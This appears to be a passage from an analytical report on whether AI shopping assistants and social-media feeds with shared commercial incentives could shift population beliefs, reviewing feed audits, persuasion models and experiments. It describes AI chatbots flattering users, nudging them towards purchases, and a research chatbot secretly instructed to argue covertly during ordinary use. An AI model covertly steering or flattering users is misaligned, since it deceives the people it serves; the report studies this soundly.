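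The experiment also casts doubt on whether all platforms tune their feeds for exactly the same measure. Under the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X had tuned its desktop feed to maximise time spent, rearranging it should have reduced that time.

### The same test accounts on several platforms

An audit with new accounts can show what a feed selects before it has much data on a user. Shortly before the 2025 German election, the campaign group Global Witness set up new accounts on TikTok, X and Instagram that followed only the official accounts of four major parties and their leaders. Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the political content shown on TikTok leaned right, compared with 72 per cent on X and 59 per cent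 on Instagram. The Instagram figure is weak evidence about that platform's recommendations, because 96 per cent of what it showed came from the eight accounts the auditors followed, whereas on TikTok only 8 per cent did.

*Democracy in the feed?* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) describes a larger audit by the University of Potsdam, which ran 268 profiles of people in their early twenties on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. Posts tagged with the name of the far-right AfD appeared first on all four platforms. A party that posts more will tend to appear more whatever the algorithm does, so for TikTok the Potsdam researchers compared each party's share of the videos that official party accounts uploaded with its share of these videos that appeared in the feeds.

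| Party | Share of uploads | Share in feeds | Feed share ÷ upload share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 2.8 |
| BSW (left-wing on the economy, against immigration) | 3.1% | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| AfD (far right) | 21.5% | 37.4% | 1.7 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 24.1% | 14.1% | 0.6 |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 0.4 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 17.1% | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| FDP (free-market liberal) | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.2 |

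The AfD had the largest share of the feeds, but The Left gained the most exposure per video uploaded. The AfD, CDU/CSU and FDP together supplied 46 per cent of the uploads and 44 per cent of the videos shown, so right-leaning parties as a group were not over-represented. Parties outside the political centre gained exposure at the expense of the rest. Jensen and colleagues suggest that tone may have helped, because between 70 and 90 per cent of posts by the AfD, BSW and The Left were negative and critical. Engagement alone does not explain the pattern, because the SPD's videos also drew many views, likes and comments but appeared relatively rarely.

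Global Witness counted posts from anyone, including supporters, and did not adjust for how much each side had posted, while the table covers only official accounts. Unofficial accounts may explain part of the rightward lean, since Democracy Reporting International found many suspect accounts promoting German parties on TikTok, mostly the AfD. By 5 March 2025 TikTok had removed 127 of these accounts, 111 of them after the organisation reported them.

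An audit's results also depend on how the auditor classifies posts. Weinmann and colleagues found that political videos that did not match a profile's interests mostly featured the far right. For the profile that followed centre-right parties, about 63 per cent of the mismatched videos did, but that figure includes videos criticising the AfD. Viewers who see repeated attacks on a party can come to think it is important without coming to like it.

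Audits of single platforms have also found a tilt towards the right. In *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) examined what X's default feed would show someone who followed comparable politicians from every party in parliament, and the feed again favoured the AfD. They linked this partly to engagement and partly to party-related factors they could not identify. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) bases its finding on 323 experiments in which test accounts in three states viewed about 394,000 videos. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a separate audit with 120 accounts on X during the same US election, in which right-leaning accounts benefited most when the feed showed posts from people a user did not follow.

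### How far the direction is shared

The evidence is strong that platforms share a method, but weak that they move opinion in the same direction. In Germany, Global Witness found more right-leaning than left-leaning content on both TikTok and X. Ibrahim and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations in the United States skewed towards Republican content. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from about 15 to 17 per cent, although liberal posts remained almost twice as common. The owners' politics may not be the only reason for these leans, because the same paper cites research that found a similar tilt on Twitter in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. Studies that use test accounts cannot measure changes in people's opinions. Only the experiment on X links a platform's own ranking to a shift in political views, and no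 one has run a comparable experiment that switches on the algorithm at TikTok, YouTube or Instagram.

Even if the platforms' feeds do share a political lean, it might reflect which politicians have adapted best to short video. Jensen and colleagues report that AfD members of the German parliament build speeches from segments of 60 to 90 seconds, so that the most provocative statements can become TikTok clips. They can post the same clips on Reels and Shorts. A party that masters short video first may gain on every platform and lose that advantage when its rivals catch up, without any company changing its algorithm.

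Companies can also change what their feeds promote while still ranking by engagement. In 2019 YouTube said it would recommend less borderline and misleading content. It soon reported a 70 per cent drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they did not subscribe to.

Feeds therefore support the argument's second premise better than its first. Ranking can change beliefs, at least on X, but companies that sell attention do not obviously gain from promoting the same political belief. Researchers could test whether their feeds still push beliefs in the same direction by recruiting people who are new to several platforms, randomly assigning them to algorithmic or chronological feeds, and asking all of them the same questions some months later.

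## Whether competition removes a shared bias

One might expect competition to correct biased advice, because advisers with opposed interests expose each other's distortions, as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer do in court, and because users leave sources that mislead them. *Competition in persuasion*, a set of slides by Gentzkow and Kamenica, traces this reasoning in rules on media ownership, American free-speech law and adversarial courts. If it applied to the ten shopping assistants, competition would gradually remove their shared bias towards a purchase, and premise 3 would fail.

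Economic theory supports the argument about exposure when interests are exactly opposed. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies "senders", people who supply information to influence a decision, in cases where their gains always add up to zero, as with lobbyists for and against a climate bill. Either lobbyist can reveal the whole truth at any time, so neither will accept a worse result than the truth would bring. If one gains from leaving a politician in doubt, the other loses and has a reason to clear up the doubt. In nearly all such cases, the politician learns enough to make the best choice. This reasoning fails when every sender gains from the politician's doubt, because then none of them has a reason to clear it up.

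### A second adviser with the same bias

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) asked when it helps to consult two biased experts instead of one. In their model, both experts know the truth, everybody knows how biased each expert is, and the second expert hears the first before speaking.

Suppose that the truth is how urgently a phone needs replacing, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The user wants to act on the true value, but each expert wants her to act on a somewhat higher one. Because she knows this, an expert can't fool her by adding ten points to every answer. An expert can credibly tell her only that the value lies in some range, such as 30 to 60, and a more biased expert has to use wider ranges. In Krishna and Morgan's main example, one expert's bias is 2.5 points on this scale and the other's is about 11. Their results imply these typical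 errors (root mean square) in the value she acts on:

| Whom the user consults | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 29 points |
| The expert with a bias of 11 points | 18 points |
| The expert with a bias of 2.5 points | 9 points |
| Both of these experts, if both answers matter | 16 points at best |
| The expert with a bias of 11 points and one biased the other way | 3 points |

Adding the more biased expert makes things worse, because if the first expert slightly overstates the urgency, the second will agree instead of correcting it. The user knows this, so she can believe only fairly coarse messages. In the best arrangement that uses both experts, she can't tell apart any values between 34 and 100, whereas the milder expert alone would tell her whether the value was above or below 60. She can always ignore the more biased expert and return to an error of 9 points, but she can't do better.

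Adding a second expert with the opposite bias can make the first more honest. Suppose the first expert wants the user to keep the phone and understates the urgency. The second expert, who wants a sale, will object, and the user will then act on a figure above the truth, which is worse for the first expert than if she had acted on the truth. The first expert is therefore better off being honest, and in this example the user learns the exact value whenever it is below 78. The benefit disappears if both experts are extremists, each preferring the most extreme action whatever the truth. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that opposed experts can reveal the whole truth if they can rebut each other.

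The users in this model lose precision, but their beliefs are right on average because they know each expert's bias and allow for it. An assistant can push users 2 points towards buying only if they don't know about its bias or don't allow for enough of it. Adding a second assistant with the same bias doesn't change the push for these users.

### When more senders reveal more

Krishna and Morgan's experts can say anything they like. In other models, senders commit in advance to how they will produce evidence, for example by commissioning a test and publishing whatever it finds. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition can increase or reduce the information people receive in these models too. They showed that competing senders always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded if and only if each sender can bring about any more informative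 outcome, whatever the others do.

The guarantee that competition reveals at least as much as collusion is weak when all the senders want people to hold the same belief. If ten companies all profit when people think that phones wear out quickly, they would agree to keep quiet about how long phones last, and competition may reveal no more than that agreement would.

The results are more encouraging when senders compete over whose offer is best. In the model from *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender discloses more about its own proposal as the number of rivals grows, and with infinitely many rivals every sender discloses everything. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders together revealed more than a single sender did. But sellers competing over whose phone is best may not tell buyers that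 their old phones still work.

Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, model two sellers and a buyer who can also buy nothing, which neither seller wants. Each seller knows only whether its own product is good. The buyer gains from a good product, loses as much from a bad one, and buys if the chance that a product is good is at least one half. When the buyer is equally likely to choose either of two good products, honesty is stable only if the chance that both are good is at least twice the chance that only seller A's is good, and at least twice the chance that only seller B's is. A seller needs claims that buyers fully believe if its rival's product is usually good, but can exaggerate if the rival's product is often bad. When all four combinations of good and bad are equally likely, a seller who always calls its product good makes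 a sale half the time, while an honest one sells three-eighths of the time.

The buyer can make honesty stable by committing in advance to a stricter rule, under which she buys less often the more doubtful a claim is. A seller that exaggerates then gains nothing, because the sales it wins by calling bad products good are offset by the sales it loses as its claims become less believable. Few people could keep to such a rule, but software that shops for them might.

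Whether competition removes a bias also depends on who wants it. In 2005 the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer distinguished slant that newspaper owners want from slant that readers want. A rival can win readers from an owner who distorts the news for private reasons, but not by removing a slant that readers enjoy. In their model, if readers share a belief and like to see it confirmed, competition lowers newspaper prices without making the newspapers more accurate. If readers disagree, newspapers slant in different directions, and someone who read all of them could form a balanced picture.

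Chatbots flatter users partly because users want it, so competition may do little to reduce flattery. The bias towards purchases comes mainly from the chatbots' owners, so competition is more likely to reduce it, provided that at least one rival doesn't share the owners' interest.

### Good advice from misaligned companies

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, make the most direct theoretical case for competition between AI companies. They ask whether someone who can use several AI systems, none of which shares her goals, can do as well as if one of them did. They model this as a game with five steps.

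1. Each company commits to a rule for how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation, as a company does when it releases a trained model.
2. The user learns how the AIs behave and decides how to question them.
3. Chance determines the state of the world, such as which illness a patient has. The user and the AIs each observe some evidence about it.
4. The user talks to the AIs and then chooses an action.
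5. The user and the companies receive payoffs that depend on the action and the state.

Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, in which no company could gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. They assume what this report calls the market alignment condition, which requires that some weighted mix of the companies' goals comes close to the user's own:

*| w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₙUₙ(a, y) + g − u(a, y) | ≤ ε* for every action *a* and state *y*

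Here *U₁* to *Uₙ* are the companies' payoffs and *u* is the user's. The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1. The constant *g* raises or lowers every option equally, so it doesn't affect which option ranks first. The number *ε* is the largest gap between the mix and the user's payoff.

The proof is based on what would happen if one company switched to the AI that would be best for the user. In an equilibrium, no company gains by doing this, so no weighted mix of the companies' payoffs rises either. One such mix is within *ε* of the user's payoff both before and after the switch, so the switch could raise her payoff by at most 2*ε*. Her payoff in equilibrium is therefore within 2*ε* of the best she could get.

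Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result.

| What the user does | What else must hold | Her payoff in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every AI and takes the action that looks best | A perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best action | At most 2*ε* below what that AI would give her |
| Consults every AI, states her beliefs honestly and usually takes the better action | Her evidence and the AIs' evidence overlap enough that each is worth less once she has the other | Near the best possible, minus 2*ε* and losses from imperfect communication and choice |
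| Compares the AIs and then uses only the best one | Nothing | At most 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her |

In the second row, the user chooses an action with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power *λm*, where *m* is the payoff she expects from it and *λ* measures how reliably she picks the better option. With *k* actions, her occasional poor choices lower her expected payoff by at most (ln *k*)/*λ*.

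The companies must also respond to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in which the two lawyers' goals add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer plans as if the judge had no other source, the judge scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information. The judge would also score 5/3 by convicting every defendant without hearing anyone, so the lawyers' advice does not improve the judge's average score in this case.

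Collina and colleagues tested the condition on American opinion surveys. For each survey, they fitted a weighted mix of nine language models' answers to the answers of each of 50 random respondents, then tested the mix on held-out questions. The best mix consistently came closer to the person's answers than the best single model did, and the fit generally improved as they added models. In other tests, they used 100 variants of one prompt to represent imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mix with weights adding up to 1 had a lower squared error than the best single variant, by about 52 per cent for ethical judgements and 71 per cent for film ratings.

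These tests make the condition plausible for questions on which models differ. They provide little evidence about questions on which companies' interests coincide, because a model's answer to a survey about gender or climate isn't its owner's commercial goal. Averaging may not remove a bias that models share. A plain average of the variants did worse on the film ratings than the best single variant, perhaps because many of them erred in the same direction.

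### The option that nobody sells

Collina and colleagues illustrate their condition with doctors who use AI systems from drug companies. Each company favours its own drug, but the paper's example assumes that these biases cancel, so that a simple average of the companies' goals equals the doctor's. That assumption can fail when the best treatment is no drug at all, because every company favours prescribing one.

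Suppose a patient with a mild illness values waiting at 1.0 and drugs A and B, which have side effects, at 0.6 each. Each drug's maker shares the patient's values but adds 1.0 to the value of its own drug.

| | Waiting | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maker of A | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Maker of B | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Equal mix of the makers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

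The equal mix removes the bias between the two drugs (*d* in the terms used for pushes), but it still ranks both above waiting. No other mix ranks waiting first either. With a weight of *w* on A's maker, drug A scores 0.6 + *w* and drug B scores 1.6 − *w*. The two scores always add up to 2.2, so at least one is 1.1 or more. Both makers are biased against waiting, which neither sells, and mixing their goals can't remove that shared bias (*c*).

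The smallest possible *ε* here is 0.25. The theorem therefore guarantees the patient a payoff of at least 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from taking a drug that the patient doesn't need.

If the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but that does not prove that anyone is harmed. The same scores can produce good or bad advice, depending on how patients use the assistants. Suppose patients can't tell a mild illness from a severe one, for which either drug is far better than waiting. Without more information they take a drug, half of them A and half B. If they consult both makers' assistants, each maker scores an average of 1.1 per mild case by keeping quiet and 1.0 by telling the patient the illness is mild. Both makers therefore keep quiet, and patients with mild illnesses take drugs they don't need.

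Suppose each patient compares the two assistants and relies only on the better one. If A's assistant recommends drug A for mild cases, B's maker scores 0.6 for each. It can win those patients by offering an assistant that tells them when their illness is mild. It then scores 1.0 for each mild case and also sells drug B to the severe ones. A's maker has to match this or lose its patients, so both assistants end up honest. Competition produces good advice here because each maker would rather see a patient take nothing than take the rival's drug, but it works only if patients can tell which assistant is more honest.

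### Personalised and anonymous models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many users with different goals. It compares personalised models, which can follow a separate rule for each user, with anonymous models, which treat all users alike. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, count as anonymous.

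Personalised models protect each user under a fairly weak condition. Each company's goals must split into a separate part for each user, and some mix of the companies' parts for a given user must come close to that user's own goals. Under this condition, if a user were getting poor advice, some company could gain by advising her better without changing what it tells anyone else.

Anonymous models can fail under the same condition. In the paper's example, one company mildly wants user 1 to learn the truth and strongly wants user 2 not to, while a second company wants the reverse. Because both users hear the same thing, both companies prefer to reveal nothing. A stronger condition restores the guarantee if the companies can reveal everything they know. Each company's goals must be a mix of the users' goals, and each user's goals must be part of at least one company's mix. Collina and colleagues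 tested both conditions on survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies, and found that the errors for the stronger condition were 30 to 40 per cent larger.

Personalisation also makes the guarantee more robust. If a new user's goals don't fit the condition, existing users keep their protection when models are personalised but can lose it when models are anonymous.

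Personalisation can protect people, although critics often treat it as a tool for manipulation. But it doesn't help against a shared bias. Every patient in the drug example faces the same two makers, and a separate rule for each patient would not make either maker want that patient to wait.

### Leaving a biased assistant

Users can restrain a company by leaving its system over what it says, but only if a less biased system exists and they notice the difference. In the earlier example, the ten assistants' pushes ranged from −1 to +5 points. Users who could see these figures could bring the average push close to zero by switching to the assistants with pushes nearest zero. If all ten pushes were between 1.5 and 2.5 points, switching would make almost no difference.

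Noticing the bias is probably the greater obstacle. Suppose one assistant recommends a purchase in 52 per cent of cases and another in 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, a user would need to put about 9,800 comparable questions to each assistant. If the rates were 54 and 50 per cent, she would need about 2,400. A consumer organisation could run such a test and publish the result, but hardly anyone makes enough similar purchases to notice the difference from experience.

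People do react when told about a bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger warning added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from that party. Other participants read only a general statement that AI systems can be biased, or saw no message.

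| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the rejected view (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased against the participant's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about the chief executive | 0.86 |

The stronger warning made ChatGPT 28 per cent less persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent), and the lighter one 23 per cent less. Of the people who saw no message, 34 per cent abandoned their original view altogether, compared with 22 per cent of those who saw the stronger warning. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued back more, and were less willing afterwards to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

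The general notice had no detectable effect on persuasion, so the standard disclaimers that companies attach to chatbots may not help much. A warning seems to need to be specific, and someone has to know about the bias to write one. Warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs, as they did in this experiment, where ChatGPT was arguing for the expert consensus. Even the stronger warning left nearly three-quarters of the effect in place. If warnings about commissions worked equally well on shopping advice, which the experiment didn't test, a push of 2 points would fall to about 1.4.

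### Companies with different interests

A neutral entrant would meet one of the two requirements for exit. In the drug example, a public health service could offer an assistant with the same goals as the patient. Putting all the weight on that assistant reduces *ε* to zero, so the guarantee holds again for patients who compare the assistants. A neutral phone adviser would have to stay in business without commissions, and it would need published tests by someone its customers already trust.

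An entrant with the opposite bias can also help. Suppose a health insurer, which saves money when patients take nothing, offers an assistant that values waiting 1.0 point more than the patient does. An equal mix of the insurer's goals and the two makers' goals gives waiting a score of 1.33 and each drug a score of 0.93. Each score is a third of a point above the patient's own, so the market alignment condition holds perfectly even though none of the three companies is neutral. Krishna and Morgan's result also supports adding such an entrant rather than another adviser who leans towards the drugs. The insurer's assistant would be dangerous as a patient's only adviser, because it would play down severe illnesses too. For phones, a repair firm could provide the opposing interest.

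Open-weight models let people run an assistant that earns no commission. But training data or the maker's tuning may have biased a model before anyone downloads it, and a company that hosts it for others can tune it again. Open models also aren't reliably less biased. In the flattery tests described earlier, Google's open-weight Gemma flattered users more often than Gemini did.

Paid services without adverts remove the reason to steer conversations towards shopping, but the companies that run them still gain if subscribers trust AI too much. Subscribers may also get the same model that the company tunes to earn advertising income from its free users.

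Paid services could even make things worse for people who stay with the free ones. Suppose, as before, that a company gains €10 million per point of push and loses trust worth €2 million times the square of the push, which makes 2.5 points the most profitable push. If a quarter of its users then leave for a neutral paid service, the gain per point falls to €7.5 million. But those users were probably the most likely to notice a bias, so suppose that the loss of trust halves, to €1 million times the square. The most profitable push is now 3.75 points. If the share of the population using the free assistants falls from 60 to 45 per cent, the aggregate effect still rises from 1.5 to about 1.7 points.

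## How small pushes add up

Premise 4 is that small pushes add up to a real shift in the population. If ten assistants each push their users by about 2 points, theSize of the combined shift may or may not be much larger than 2 points. That depends on how pushes combine across people who use different assistants, and within one person who sees the same message many times.

### Averaging across people

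Suppose that each person uses one of *N* assistants, that the assistants have equal numbers of users, and that nobody knows in advance which way any of them leans. Each push is then like a random draw with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. If every pair of pushes has a correlation of *r*, the average push has a standard deviation of

*s × √((1 + (N − 1)r) / N)*

Under the root, the 1 comes from each assistant's own variation, and (*N* − 1)*r* comes from what it shares with the others.

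| Correlation between pushes | Spread of the average, 10 assistants | Spread of the average, 100 assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32*s* | 0.10*s* |
| 0.1 | 0.44*s* | 0.33*s* |
| 0.5 | 0.74*s* | 0.71*s* |
| 1 | *s* | *s* |

Independent pushes mostly cancel, and they cancel more completely as the number of assistants grows. Even a weak correlation limits this. If it is 0.1, the spread of the average never falls below 0.32*s*, however many assistants there are. The formula gives the likely distance from neutral but not the direction, which a shared incentive would determine.

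Pushes also cancel less when market shares are unequal. If one assistant has 55 per cent of users and nine others have 5 per cent each, the spread of the average is 0.57*s* even with no correlation, because the average depends mostly on the largest assistant.

However strong the correlation, the average push can't vary more than a single push. Suppose ten assistants have equal shares of the population, and each moves its users by 0.034 SD, the effect of covert persuasion in a field experiment described below. The population then moves by 0.034 SD, not 0.34. If only one of the ten pushed, the population would move by 0.0034 SD. Correlated pushes therefore move the population ten times as far as one company could alone, but they don't move any individual user further.

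A shift of 0.034 SD would raise support on an evenly divided question from 50 to about 51.4 per cent, if opinions follow a bell curve. Among 100 million adults, that is about 1.4 million more supporters. A change that size could decide a close referendum, although nobody would notice it among their friends.

### What a single conversation can do

Pushes are much larger when people talk with an AI instructed to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight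 paid hours preparing.

The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and talking to a canvasser raised them by 7 pence.

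The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

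Conversations about presidential candidates have smaller effects. In experiments Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chatbot moved people by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, which he called "not a huge effect" but substantially more than one would expect from campaign adverts. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, chatbots that supported a participant's own candidate had little effect. Nature Asia points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary campaign.

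Political adverts have even smaller effects. In 2016 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign adverts on about 34,000 people. The average advert changed a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with the message, the sender or the audience. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as door-knocking and mailings. Their best estimate was that this contact has no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections.

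Persuasion appears to work better where people know less. *Nature*'s commentary on the election experiments, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports a shift of more than ten points on a ballot measure in Massachusetts. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) cites research that found television adverts several times more effective in lower-level races than in presidential ones. This evidence suggests that a shopping assistant could change beliefs about phone batteries more easily than a presidential campaign could change votes, because few people have a settled opinion about how long a battery should last.

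### Repetition, decay and saturation

A person who uses an assistant every week may meet the same lean fifty times a year. If each week's use moves a belief by *a*, and a fraction *λ* of the accumulated change survives to the following week, the change after *n* weeks is

*a × (1 − λⁿ) / (1 − λ)*

The total shift in belief grows quickly at first, then levels off at *a* / (1 − *λ*), when each week's push only replaces what has faded. The level it reaches depends on how fast people return to their old views, which several experiments have measured.

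| Experiment | Immediate effect | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, one chat with GPT-4o | About 10 points | One month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | About 2 points | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, several models | 12.9 points | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

If 40 per cent of a push's effect survives for a month, about 80 per cent survives for a week. The combined effect of weekly pushes would then level off at about five times the effect of one push, and would reach 83 per cent of that level in eight weeks.

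However, the decay probably slows over time. If 40 per cent of the effect survived each month, only about a ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, yet the 2026 experiments still found an effect of 1.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Part of a change in belief may therefore last for a long time. If 14 per cent of every push never faded, a year of weekly pushes would leave about seven times the effect of one push, plus whatever had not yet faded from the rest. For donations, though, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

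The fiftieth push is unlikely to work as well as the first, though these sums assume it does. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students hear the same message up to five times. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, as listeners began to think of more objections. An assistant can make repetition less tedious by varying its reasons, but new reasons also seem to bring diminishing returns. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one, and was 4.2 points more persuasive. The researchers related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, and on that pattern a further 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, which is more than most people would read about a phone.

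Repetition can make up for a less persuasive source. *How social media creators shape mass politics* describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which followers trusted the most political creators less than those who avoided overt partisanship. Exploratory analyses suggest that the political creators eventually persuaded people through the volume of their content.

Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated AI conversations as an open question, so how to interpret the 2-point push in the running example depends on when it was measured. A push measured after a year of use already includes any effect of repetition, while one measured after a single conversation might grow several times larger or fade within weeks.

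### One-sided and two-sided flows

The arithmetic so far assumes that each assistant's push has the same effect whatever else its users hear. The political scientist John Zaller gave a reason to doubt this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, a message influences people only if they receive it and then accept it. He argues that people don't usually have a finished opinion, so when asked for one, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind. Their answers therefore depend on the balance of considerations they have accepted.

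Suppose a phone owner has five reasons to replace her old phone and five to keep it, and each is equally likely to come to mind. The chance that she answers in favour of replacing it is 50 per cent. If she then accepts two more reasons to replace it, the chance rises to 7 in 12, or 58 per cent. If she also accepts two more reasons to keep it, the chance returns to 50 per cent, although she has heard four messages instead of two.

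Zaller used American opinion on the Vietnam War to illustrate the difference. In 1964, when leaders of both parties backed the war, people who followed politics closely were more likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970 the leaders disagreed, and attentive liberals and conservatives had moved apart. People resist a message mainly when they have learned from someone they trust that it conflicts with their values, and they hear few such warnings when the messages are one-sided.

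Two-sided flows may also explain why campaign contact seems to have so little effect in general elections, where each party's messages counter the other's. A shared incentive could remove that opposition. If every assistant leans towards a purchase, none of them gives reasons for keeping the phone, and each push may then have more effect than it would if the other nine were neutral. Unlike the averaging across people, this would multiply the effect of each push. The size of the increase would depend on how much of what people hear comes from assistants, because neighbours, repair shops and consumer magazines would still give the other side.

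Some evidence suggests that an opposing message can undo an AI's persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the increase. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it far worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would work less well on the shopping assistants, which can encourage a purchase by choosing which true reasons to mention.

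A person who uses three assistants does not necessarily hear three times as much, because she may divide the same questions among them. A shopping assistant, a video feed and an advert are more likely to add to one another's influence, because they reach her at different moments.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee that people receive the message, because they pay participants to discuss the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose during ordinary use. They built an AI service comparable to ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could carry over their preferences from the AI they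 already used. After giving participants four weeks to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups.

One group of 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everybody. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups, of 1,106 and 632 people, used the same service without these instructions. At the end, the group of 632 also had one open conversation about basic income with a chatbot that argued against their view, while everybody else chatted about autumn.

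Velez and colleagues picked a topic, basic income, on which they expected persuasion to be easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. Some AI developers have also taken an interest in basic income, so support for it resembles the beliefs that AI companies might share a reason to promote.

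| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued (95% confidence interval) | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions on basic income combined | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments. The covert effect on the combined questions was barely statistically significant on a preregistered one-sided test. The 1-point shift on the specific policy is not distinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval also includes shifts of up to 3.7 points, which would matter in many elections.

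One reason for the small effect is that the treated group rarely saw the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested questions about money to everyone's home page, and the share of the group who had seen a mention rose to 60 per cent by the end.

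The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from people whose chatbot had argued its assigned side at least once, their views shifted by about 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The researchers also divided participants into thirds by how often their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot an opening. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third's views shifted no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

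The covert arguments were short. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, while the chatbot wrote 212 words in the open one. The effect may also have faded quickly. It was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, compared with 0.059 SD for an opening in the previous week. People's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the comparison is only suggestive.

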